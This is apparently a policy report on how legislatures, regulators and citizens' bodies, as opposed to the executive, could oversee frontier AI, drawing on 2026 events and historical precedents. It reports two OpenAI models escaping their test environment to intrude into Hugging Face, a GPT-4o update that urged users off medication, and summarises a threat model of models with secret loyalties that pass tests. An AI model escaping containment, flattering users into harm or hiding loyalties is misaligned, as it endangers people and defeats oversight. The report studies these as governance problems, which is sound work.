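# Democratic oversight of frontier AI without executive control

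## What would democratic oversight of frontier AI mean?

Democratic oversight of frontier AI means that the public, or institutions that answer to the public, control decisions about this technology. Frontier AI consists of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A model may lose this status within a year as more capable ones appear. General-purpose models can write prose, program, analyse data and operate other software without separate training for each task.

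Governments already supervise frontier AI to some extent, mostly through the executive, meaning the president or prime minister, the ministers and the departments they direct. Other institutions could supervise it too. Legislatures pass statutes, and independent regulators, whose members the executive cannot direct or freely dismiss, apply them. Voters decide questions in referendums. Citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lottery from the population, study an issue and vote on recommendations.

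The nearest legal equivalent to "frontier AI" is the European Union's category of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", though the two may not match exactly. The EU's 2024 AI Act places extra duties on the makers of these models. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

### Five decisions

A company that builds a frontier model makes at least five decisions that outsiders might want to oversee. It decides whether to train the model, which commits a great deal of money and computing power before anyone knows exactly what the model will be able to do. It decides whether to use the model internally, for example to write code or run experiments. It decides whether and how to release the model. The options include admitting a few selected customers, offering the model to everyone through the company's own servers, and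 publishing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. It decides which uses to restrict. Finally, it decides whether to withdraw the model, although it cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded. The word "deployment" covers both internal use and release.

A model can harm outsiders before it is released. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had gone beyond their test environment and intruded into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An overseer with power only over releases would have had nothing to decide in this case. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

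A well-known example of withdrawal began in April 2025, when OpenAI quietly updated GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) recounts that users complained online that the new version encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. The decision to withdraw the update remained with OpenAI, which reversed it about a week later.

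Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Democratic AI is Possible* that the moral case for sharing power over a decision is stronger when it harms or benefits third parties, when those people cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense of a democratic process. One of their examples is the safety threshold a model must meet before release. Most changes to a chatbot's manner would presumably fail the third condition, though the GPT-4o episode suggests that companies cannot always tell in advance which changes are minor.

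### Who decides today

In the United States the company ordinarily takes all five decisions. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the federal government a voluntary role before release. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the director of the National Security Agency determines which systems count as "covered frontier models", and developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The White House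 finalised the detailed framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so citizens could not read the terms of the government's testing.

Congress had not filled the gap by that point. House committees cleared eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One of them would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits. Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft, which would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

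The European Union goes further by requiring makers of the most advanced models to address risks of cyberattack, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Companies still decide what to train and when to release it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents (Article 91 of the AI Act), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). 高 adds that the Commission can require a company to take a model off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

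The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office. The OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) describes the office as a Commission body, which the Commission set up by its own decision in January 2024. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the Commission alone supervises and enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Since the Commission is the EU's executive, the AI Office is part of an executive, not an independent regulator. The office is somewhat separate from national governments, and the European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a vote of censure, but no rule protects the office's staff from direction by the Commission's leadership.

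Its capacity is a separate worry. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030, a figure that Lawfare cites in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The United Kingdom has no statute specific to frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but it relies on the companies' consent for access and is part of the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. General laws, such as those on data protection, still apply to AI companies, and independent regulators enforce some of them. But no independent regulator or body of citizens in any of the three jurisdictions has a specific mandate to approve or refuse the release of a frontier model.

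### Levels of authority

"Giving the public a say" can mean anything from an online comment form to a veto. Five levels of authority cover most of that range. The best-known alternative scale is the Democracy Levels framework of Ovadya and colleagues, who took the idea from the levels of automation for self-driving cars. It measures how far a "unilateral authority", such as a company or a government, has handed its power over a given matter to a democratic process. It starts at Level 0, where the authority decides everything itself.

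| Authority of the public body | What it means in practice | Nearest Democracy Level |
|---|---|---|
| Being heard | The decision-maker receives the body's views and may ignore them | Level 1: the process informs the authority |
| Being owed a reasoned reply | The decision-maker must answer recommendations and give reasons | None; it falls between Levels 1 and 2 |
| Setting the agenda | The body chooses which question it or the decision-maker takes up | Part of Level 5: control over when and how processes run |
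| Triggering a vote | The body can oblige a legislature or the electorate to vote | Partly Level 4: a preset condition starts a binding process |
| Deciding or vetoing | The body makes the decision or can stop it | Level 3 and above: outputs bind the authority |

The two scales differ. At Level 2, a democratic process produces a complete decision, such as a finished set of rules, which takes effect by default unless the authority amends or vetoes it through a procedure fixed beforehand. This is considerably stronger than a duty to respond, which a minister can meet by writing a refusal and changing nothing.

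The rungs are also in a different order. Ovadya and colleagues place control over timing and procedure at the top, because each of their higher levels builds on binding power. Existing institutions often have some of these powers without the others. A permanent citizens' council may choose its own topics but only make recommendations, and people who collect enough signatures may force a referendum even though nobody has to give them a reasoned answer.

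One organisation can occupy several levels at once. Meta created its Oversight Board to review the company's content moderation decisions. The board's rulings on individual posts are binding, which Ovadya and colleagues place at Level 4, but its broader policy opinions are advisory and reach only Level 1. Meta did not design the board to represent the public. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for a model to follow. The company then adapted the results, which arguably moved it from Level 0 to Level 1. The project could have counted as Level 2 if Anthropic had set criteria in advance for accepting or rejecting the principles, and as Level 3 if it had made a binding promise to adopt them.

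The framework also has quality tests, which cover the process itself (such as whether participants are representative and well informed), the authority's ability to bind itself, and public trust. Its creators warn that moving up the scale with a defective process can lock an authority into a bad decision. They answer the objection that governments should simply regulate by arguing that companies are closer to the facts and can act faster, and that politicians may themselves try to entrench their power. The risk of entrenchment counts against relying on an executive, but it gives no reason to trust a process that a company controls.

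### Independence from the executive

The level of authority leaves open whose body it is. A ministry could promise to obey a citizens' panel and still pick the panel's members and write its question. Five questions help to show how far a body is independent of the executive:

1. Who convenes it? If only a minister can call the body together, it will never meet on a subject that the minister prefers to avoid.
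2. Who chooses its members? Appointment allows the executive to favour people who agree with it. A lottery removes most of that discretion, though someone must still define the population and run the draw.
3. Who sets its question? A panel that may discuss only how to release a model safely has no chance to conclude that the company should not release it.
4. Who pays for it? An executive that controls a body's annual budget can weaken it without changing a word of its legal powers.
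5. Who enforces its decisions? If enforcement depends on the goodwill of the department that lost the argument, formal authority may be worth little.

These are matters of degree, and the fifth is hard for anyone to satisfy fully, since even courts rely on officials to carry out their judgments. The AI Office does badly on most of them because the Commission created it, staffs it and supervises its work. As 高 describes, anyone can report a suspected breach of the rules to the Office, but this gives them only a right to be heard.

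The same questions expose dependence on companies. Claudia Chwalisz, who heads DemocracyNext, applied similar ones to the public consultations of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in a speech that her organisation summarised in *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*. She argued that the laboratories keep control of the agenda and that the public's input stays advisory. She also criticised narrow samples and the exclusion of people who know nothing about AI. She regards the exercises as useful building blocks but doubts that a process can oversee the organisation that commissions it. That doubt applies equally to a government department that runs an assembly on its own policy.

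### Real influence

Formal authority and independence are part of an oversight body's design, but whether the body matters depends on outcomes. It has real influence over a decision if that decision would have gone differently without it.

The definition is simple, but evidence for it is hard to find because nobody can observe the decision a government would have made otherwise. In France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, for example, 150 citizens chosen by lottery produced 149 proposals, which the president had promised to pass on "without a filter" (Ter-Minassian 2025, *Democratizing AI Governance*). A 2021 climate law drew on them but weakened several of the main ones. Counting adopted proposals would overstate the convention's influence where ministers had already planned the same measure, and understate it where a weakened clause would not otherwise have existed.

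Missing records also make it hard to tell whether public participation changed a law. A commission in Brazil spent more than 240 days on a draft AI law, holding seminars and public hearings, and a Senate committee later incorporated 85 amendments. Ter-Minassian still found it unclear whether public contributions had changed the bill's provisions, so the hearings show little more than that people had a chance to speak.

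The GPT-4o reversal is better evidence than either. OpenAI had already released the update, and it changed course within days as complaints accumulated. Dai and colleagues consider the users' feedback essential, since the company had failed to spot the problem beforehand. This kind of timing is persuasive because the decision-maker's earlier position is on record. The case also shows that influence is possible without authority, since the users had none and formed no public body. Observers can also make the reverse error and overlook influence, because a body that never uses its veto may look idle when officials have been shaping their proposals to avoid a veto.

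The most useful evidence is a clear statement of what the decision-maker intended before the public body reported, followed by a change that other pressures do not readily explain. Written reasons for accepting or rejecting each recommendation also help, so the duty to respond has some value even when the decision-maker rejects a recommendation.

### What the public wants

Polls in 2026 found that most Americans were uneasy about the speed of AI development. Hendrix (2026) compares five of these polls in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

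| Pollster and dates | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether the use of AI is moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What US companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | 55% stop (12%) or slow down (43%) |
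| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Whether companies should stop or slow down powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, keep the current pace or move faster | 77% stop (30%) or slow down (47%) |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology in the US is developing too fast, not fast enough or about right | 64% too fast |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% too quickly |

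The widest gap, 22 percentage points, is between two polls taken about a week apart. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems" and proposed a pause until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News and YouGov asked about research and development in general, with no such condition. The wording probably accounts for part of the difference, though the pollsters also drew different samples. Fox News asked about the use of AI rather than its development, months before the Hugging Face intrusion.

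Democrats were more worried than Republicans in all four polls with a party breakdown. The share of Republicans who were worried ranged from 41% in the CBS News/YouGov poll to 59% in the Economist/YouGov poll, and exceeded half in three of the four. None of the five questions covered who should set the pace. A respondent who wants AI companies to slow down might want Congress, the president, a regulator or the companies themselves to make that decision.

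## Why keep control out of the executive's hands?

An elected government is the obvious choice to control frontier AI, and in most countries it would do so by default. The arguments against relying on it concern how much power AI could give a leader, the government's own stake in the technology, how easily one person can reverse a policy, and how governments treat companies that refuse official demands.

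### Concentration of power

The most serious argument starts from the fact that rulers have long been limited by their need for other people's help. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop it in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. Someone who wants to seize power unlawfully needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the state and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these groups can refuse. In December 2024, for example, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but legislators still met and voted against the decree within hours. The Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

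Sufficiently capable AI could gradually remove a head of state's need for other people's cooperation. Armies and ministries adopt AI for ordinary reasons, such as cost and speed. As the systems improve, they take over whole jobs, including those of people who might have refused an unlawful order. Somebody has to decide whose instructions the systems follow, and a head of state could insist that they obey him personally. Once systems loyal to him do enough of the fighting and administration, he no longer has to persuade anyone, and objections from the remaining staff make little difference.

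Davidson and colleagues describe two other routes. A developer could build a secret loyalty into a model. The model would pass its security tests and act on that loyalty only after a military had deployed it. Or a few people in a government or company could keep the best models to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computer systems.

Armies still need soldiers, so the full argument is about future systems. Replacing only some people would matter sooner, because mass surveillance depends on people to read and sort what the state collects, and AI can already do much of that work. The danger comes largely from the government's own use of AI, so an assembly that licensed public releases but had no say over military or police use would leave most of it untouched. *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes remedies that include auditing for secret loyalties, giving several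 institutions access to frontier systems, and buying from more than one supplier. These would spread control among many parties, including the executive. They also apply to companies, because two of the three routes could run through an AI laboratory.

### Conflict of interest

Governments have their own reasons to want frontier AI quickly. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang argue that the US and Chinese governments each fear that slowing down first would give the other an advantage. They say American companies and officials then cite China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

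Landemore and Tang compare the AI race between the two governments to a "stag hunt" from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position, but each could leave and catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter settles for the hare only after losing faith in the others. On this view, both governments would prefer a shared slowdown to a temporary lead, and they race because neither trusts the other to hold back. Landemore and Tang conclude that each side needs a way to verify the other's conduct and a witness that both find credible. They would make a global citizens' assembly that witness.

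People inside the industry also describe this pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that companies and countries face intense competition not to slow down alone. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. But they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. That request also supports the case for executive control, since a citizens' body cannot sign a treaty with China or open American data centres to Chinese inspectors.

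Better assurance can be enough to slow the race only if the race is a stag hunt, meaning that both governments would rather share a slowdown than win. Moving the decision to another national institution would not end the rivalry, because legislators and ordinary citizens can fear China as much as a president does. But they would be free of some of the executive's interests, such as its wish to use the technology in the armed forces.

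### Instability

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government when they were training models above a very high threshold of computing power, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. Three days later he ordered agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. In June 2026 he signed an order introducing voluntary testing before release. The two presidents made these changes in under three years, without a vote in Congress.

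Trump's public position on AI also changed during autumn 2026. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Reuters reported that in early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

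The new task force did little to settle the policy. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Trump said that it would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026), but he did not say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

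Reversing a policy can be justified. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, so revoking it kept a pledge voters could read before the election. Rules for a fast-moving technology also need revision, and an independent body could keep a mistaken rule for years. The stronger complaint is that a president can make or undo such a policy in a day, without a vote or any obligation to answer objections. Companies then have little reason to invest in complying with a rule that may not survive the next election.

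### Pressure on companies

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop terms that prohibited the military from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Human soldiers or analysts might refuse to take part in either, so the dispute also bears on the concentration of power.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance, arguing that Claude was not reliable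 enough for the first and that AI enabled forms of the second that existing law did not anticipate.

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government and the Pentagon's partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to obtain Claude without the limits. He was threatening to label the company a danger to national security while also treating it as essential.

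Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on unrelated work. Several agencies blocked Claude that day, and the Treasury and others followed within a week. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March.

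The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue in her court concerns sabotage by an adversary, but the government did not dispute that Anthropic was unable to access or alter Claude once it was running on military systems. The day after the formal designation, the under secretary whose memorandum had called Anthropic hostile emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

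Her ruling in the Northern District of California still left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. She rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because Anthropic had not shown this clearly enough.

In the other case, the court sided with the government. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one under a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it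 unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also rejected the company's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

Lin's ruling was still in effect when the appeals court issued its own. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's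 Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November.

The dispute is good evidence that an executive can quickly impose heavy costs on a company that keeps a safety limit. Anthropic told the California court, without contradiction, that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Companies might be reluctant to obey an independent overseer if doing so meant losing the government's business.

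It is weaker evidence for public control, because the limits were Anthropic's own and no public body had approved them. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, defended the Pentagon on this point. Thayer (2026) wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that military planners face uncertainty when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Without a statute on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance, the choice fell to a supplier and its customer rather than to elected legislators.

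### The case for the executive

The executive can act quickly. Agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of Trump's post of 27 February. That speed was alarming in a contract dispute, but it would be welcome if a model were breaking into hospital networks. Congress is slow, as the unfinished AI bills of 2026 show, and citizens' assemblies usually meet over several weekends. But few decisions about frontier AI are emergencies. A legislature can set safety standards in advance, and it could let officials suspend a model for a few weeks, provided another body then confirms or lifts the suspension.

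Governments also know things they cannot publish. Whether a model is too dangerous to release may depend on what foreign hackers can already do, or on an unrepaired weakness in a power grid. Anthropic briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before making it available outside the company. Citizens chosen by lottery would ordinarily have no security clearance, and judges may doubt their own authority. At a hearing in May, two of the three appeal judges asked whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

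Secrecy can hide whether the government's case is weak or strong. Lin found that a four-page memorandum contained the government's whole rationale, but the D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the exclusion under the other law, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Some legislators and judges already see classified material, and a regulator's staff could obtain clearance, so the need for secrecy does not require the executive to decide alone. It is, however, a strong reason not to leave such decisions to a body that works entirely in public.

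The executive also has an advantage in enforcement. It has inspectors, prosecutors and police, controls exports, and buys enough from AI companies to influence them without any new law. If an assembly voted to stop a training run and the company carried on, the assembly would have none of these means to stop it.

The executive also has an electoral mandate. Voters choose a president or a parliamentary majority and can remove them, but nobody votes for a regulator or for people picked by lottery. Hegseth objected that "unelected tech executives" were trying to control the armed forces, and Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. A citizens' assembly could claim to resemble the population, but people who disliked its decision could not vote its members out.

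This objection is much weaker against legislatures, which have their own mandates, or against referendums. An election fought on dozens of issues also reveals little about how fast voters want AI to develop. And the executive's mandate depends on the next election being fair, which a leader with a loyal AI workforce could threaten.

### Who decides and who carries out the decision

Speed, intelligence and enforcement are mainly abilities a state needs no matter who decides. Only the mandate directly concerns who has the right to decide. A legislature, regulator or assembly could therefore rule on a model's release while officials test it, inspect the company and collect any fines.

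Officials can still weaken a decision by delaying it, reading it narrowly or withholding information. Even full compliance may change less than the winning side hoped. The court could strike down an unlawful punishment, but it could not make the Pentagon want to use Claude. The government obeyed Lin's temporary order for more than five months, yet the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

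Deadlines, published reasons and a right to go to court all make evasion harder. If a company may release a model unless officials block it, officials can still defeat a public veto by doing nothing. A licence requirement makes the company wait until the public body agrees, though someone must still act against a company that ignores the rule. Restraining the executive's own use of AI is harder, because the officials who would carry out the decision work for the people it restrains, so it needs courts, auditors or legislators with their own access to the systems.

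## Have legislatures and independent regulators controlled technologies?

Elected legislatures have stopped technologies that presidents wanted, usually by refusing to pay for them. This works best when the government is the main customer. When private companies finance a technology, legislators have no funding to cut, so they must ban it or create a licensing body. They have done both in other fields, but American laws on frontier AI so far mainly require developers to publish and report information.

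### Refusing to pay

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy committed the federal government to helping industry build a supersonic airliner, and the government paid most of the cost of developing Boeing's design. Opponents objected to the expense and to sonic booms, the shock waves that reach the ground along a supersonic aircraft's path. President Richard Nixon supported the project, but a panel convened by his own science office in 1969 and led by the physicist Richard Garwin advised ending it. The White House kept the panel's report secret, but Garwin publicly presented his objections to Congress. In March 1971 both chambers refused further money, the Senate by 51 votes to 46, and Boeing abandoned its prototypes.

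Congress influenced the outcome, since it voted against Nixon's stated position. But the vote decided only whether taxpayers would bear the financial risk. Boeing could still have built the aircraft with private money, but did not. The Federal Aviation Administration, an executive agency, banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and in June 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to repeal the ban.

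Congress used the same power against Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme begun in 2002. Its managers hoped to detect terrorist plots by searching huge collections of records, including travel and purchases. After a public outcry, Congress made further funding conditional on a detailed report and barred the Pentagon from using the system on Americans without specific authorisation. The Pentagon renamed the programme "Terrorism Information Awareness". In September 2003 Congress defunded the programme and closed the office that ran it.

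The closure was only partial, because the same law allowed work to continue on tools for foreign intelligence, with the details in a classified annex. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that central parts of the programme had moved to a research unit at the National Security Agency under new code names. Congress had removed the programme from public view and from the Pentagon's research agency, but the executive kept much of the technology.

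Companies pay for most frontier AI themselves, so Congress could not stop a training run by withholding money. It could refuse to fund particular military, intelligence or police uses. Legislators would need to track that work through classified budgets, which most of them never see in any detail.

### Expertise inside the legislature

A legislature that depends on ministries for its facts will find it hard to contradict those ministries. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to have its own source of facts. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, governed the office, which produced about 750 studies before it closed in 1995.

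Some of the office's reports preceded changes in the law. A 1983 review found little scientific support for screening employees with lie detectors, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from doing so. An earlier analysis found that vaccinating older people against pneumococcal pneumonia was worth the cost, and Congress then added the vaccine to Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. In both cases, the office had no power except to inform Congress. It usually set out options without recommending one, which protected it from charges of partisanship but makes its influence difficult to trace.

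Congress's Office of Technology Assessment showed its independence from the executive in 1984, when it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter. He concluded that a near-perfect missile defence in space was a remote prospect, which contradicted one of President Ronald Reagan's main policies. Pentagon officials asked the office to withdraw the paper, but it declined after outside experts had reviewed the work.

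Congress itself closed the office. Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising to shrink government, and cutting one of Congress's own agencies, which cost about $22 million a year, was an easy way to begin. Critics also complained that its studies took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere, and some Republicans still resented its reports on missile defence. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could revive the office by funding it. Several European parliaments copied the model, and the Danish Board of Technology added panels of ordinary citizens to it.

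### Licensing at arm's length

British legislators faced a privately available and morally divisive technology after the first birth from in vitro fertilisation in 1978. The government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported in 1984. It recommended that scientists be allowed to study human embryos only under licence and for no more than 14 days after fertilisation. Around then, the "primitive streak" appears, a line of cells that marks where the body will form, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Warnock thought the exact number of days mattered less than having a number that anyone could check. Three of the sixteen members opposed all research on embryos.

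Parliament took six years to legislate on embryo research. In 1985 a bill to ban it won a large majority at its second reading in the House of Commons, and opponents defeated the bill only by using up the available time. Scientists set up a voluntary licensing body in the meantime. In 1990 MPs, voting without party instructions, supported regulated research by 364 votes to 193. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act put the 14-day limit into criminal law and created an authority to license clinics and research projects.

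The Act keeps the professions from controlling their own regulator. Doctors, embryo researchers and people who commission or fund such research cannot serve as chair or deputy chair of the authority. These groups must make up at least a third of the other members but fewer than half. However, the health secretary appoints every member, so the lay majority is not a random sample of the public.

The executive has kept other powers too. In 2010 the government announced that it would abolish the authority and divide its work among larger regulators, and it dropped the plan in 2013 after most respondents to a consultation objected. Ministers also decide when to bring new regulations to Parliament. But the authority collects most of its income from the clinics it licenses, so a minister cannot easily cut off its funding, and officials do not decide individual applications.

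Parliament and the authority made separate decisions about a treatment for mitochondrial disease. Doctors wanted to replace faulty mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, by using part of a donor's egg. The authority, a specialist body, organised scientific reviews and a public consultation. Parliament then permitted the technique by approving regulations in 2015, and the authority decided case by case which patients could have it. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births.

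A similar law on AI could set a limit, such as a ban on releasing models with certain capabilities, and leave a regulator to judge each model against it. The embryo rule hardly restricted scientists for its first quarter of a century, because no laboratory could keep a human embryo alive for close to 14 days until 2016. An AI limit strict enough to matter would block profitable work from the start. A regulator would also find a model's capabilities harder to measure than an embryo's age.

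### Approval before purchase

Many American cities require their elected council to approve surveillance technology before the police acquire it. The American Civil Liberties Union began a national campaign for these laws in 2016. Without such a law, councillors usually learn of a system after the police have started using it.

Oakland, California, has one of the most developed versions. The city had accepted federal money for a centre that would combine feeds from cameras and other sensors across the city. In 2014, after months of protest, the council restricted the centre to the port. It then created a Privacy Advisory Commission of nine residents, one chosen by the mayor and one by each council member. Under a 2018 ordinance, a city department that wants a new surveillance tool must go through several steps:

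1. It writes a report on the tool's likely effects and a policy for its use.
2. The commission examines both documents in public and makes a recommendation. If it takes longer than 90 days, the department may go ahead to the council without one.
3. The council holds a public hearing and may approve the tool only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs.
4. The department reports each year on how it has used the tool, and residents can sue over violations.

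The commission has only a right to be heard, and the council decides. Its advice has still changed policy. In 2019 the council banned city departments from using facial recognition, with the commission's support. But in December 2025 the council went against the commission's advice and approved a contract with Flock Safety, which makes cameras that read number plates.

Legislatures have been better at reviewing surveillance technology for approval than at making police comply with their rules. Records that the *San Francisco Standard* obtained in 2025 indicated that other police forces had searched Oakland's license plate data for federal agencies, although a 2015 state law prohibits sharing the data with those agencies. A New Orleans ordinance limited facial recognition to searches for particular suspects, but the *Washington Post* reported in 2025 that police had been receiving live facial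 recognition alerts from a private camera network for about two years. The police had not bought the system, so it had never come up for approval.

Executives have also found lawful ways around the councils. In March 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced that the state highway patrol would install about 480 plate-reading cameras in Oakland and the surrounding area. City ordinances do not bind the highway patrol because it is a state agency. That month San Francisco voters passed a measure, put on the ballot by Mayor London Breed, that lets the police use a new surveillance tool for up to a year before they seek approval. San Diego's council narrowed its own ordinance in 2024 after officials complained about the workload.

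These laws give elected members a veto over what their own government buys. An AI equivalent would have them vote before a ministry or police force adopted a frontier model for sensitive work. It would need to cover services the agency borrows or receives free, since those were the gap in New Orleans.

### State laws on frontier AI

California's legislature was the first in the United States to pass a bill aimed at catastrophic harm from frontier models. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that a law based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because it left out smaller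 models and applied regardless of whether a system was used in risky settings. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but has not done so for more than four decades.

Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their report shaped a narrower bill, SB 53, which he signed a year later. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to changes that brought it close to California's law.

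| Bill | Ban on unreasonably dangerous releases | Serious incidents | Largest fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Yes | Report to the attorney general within 72 hours | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% |
| SB 53 (in force January 2026) | No | Report to the Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act as the legislature passed it | Yes | Report to the attorney general and the homeland security division within 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
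| RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | No | Report to the state within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

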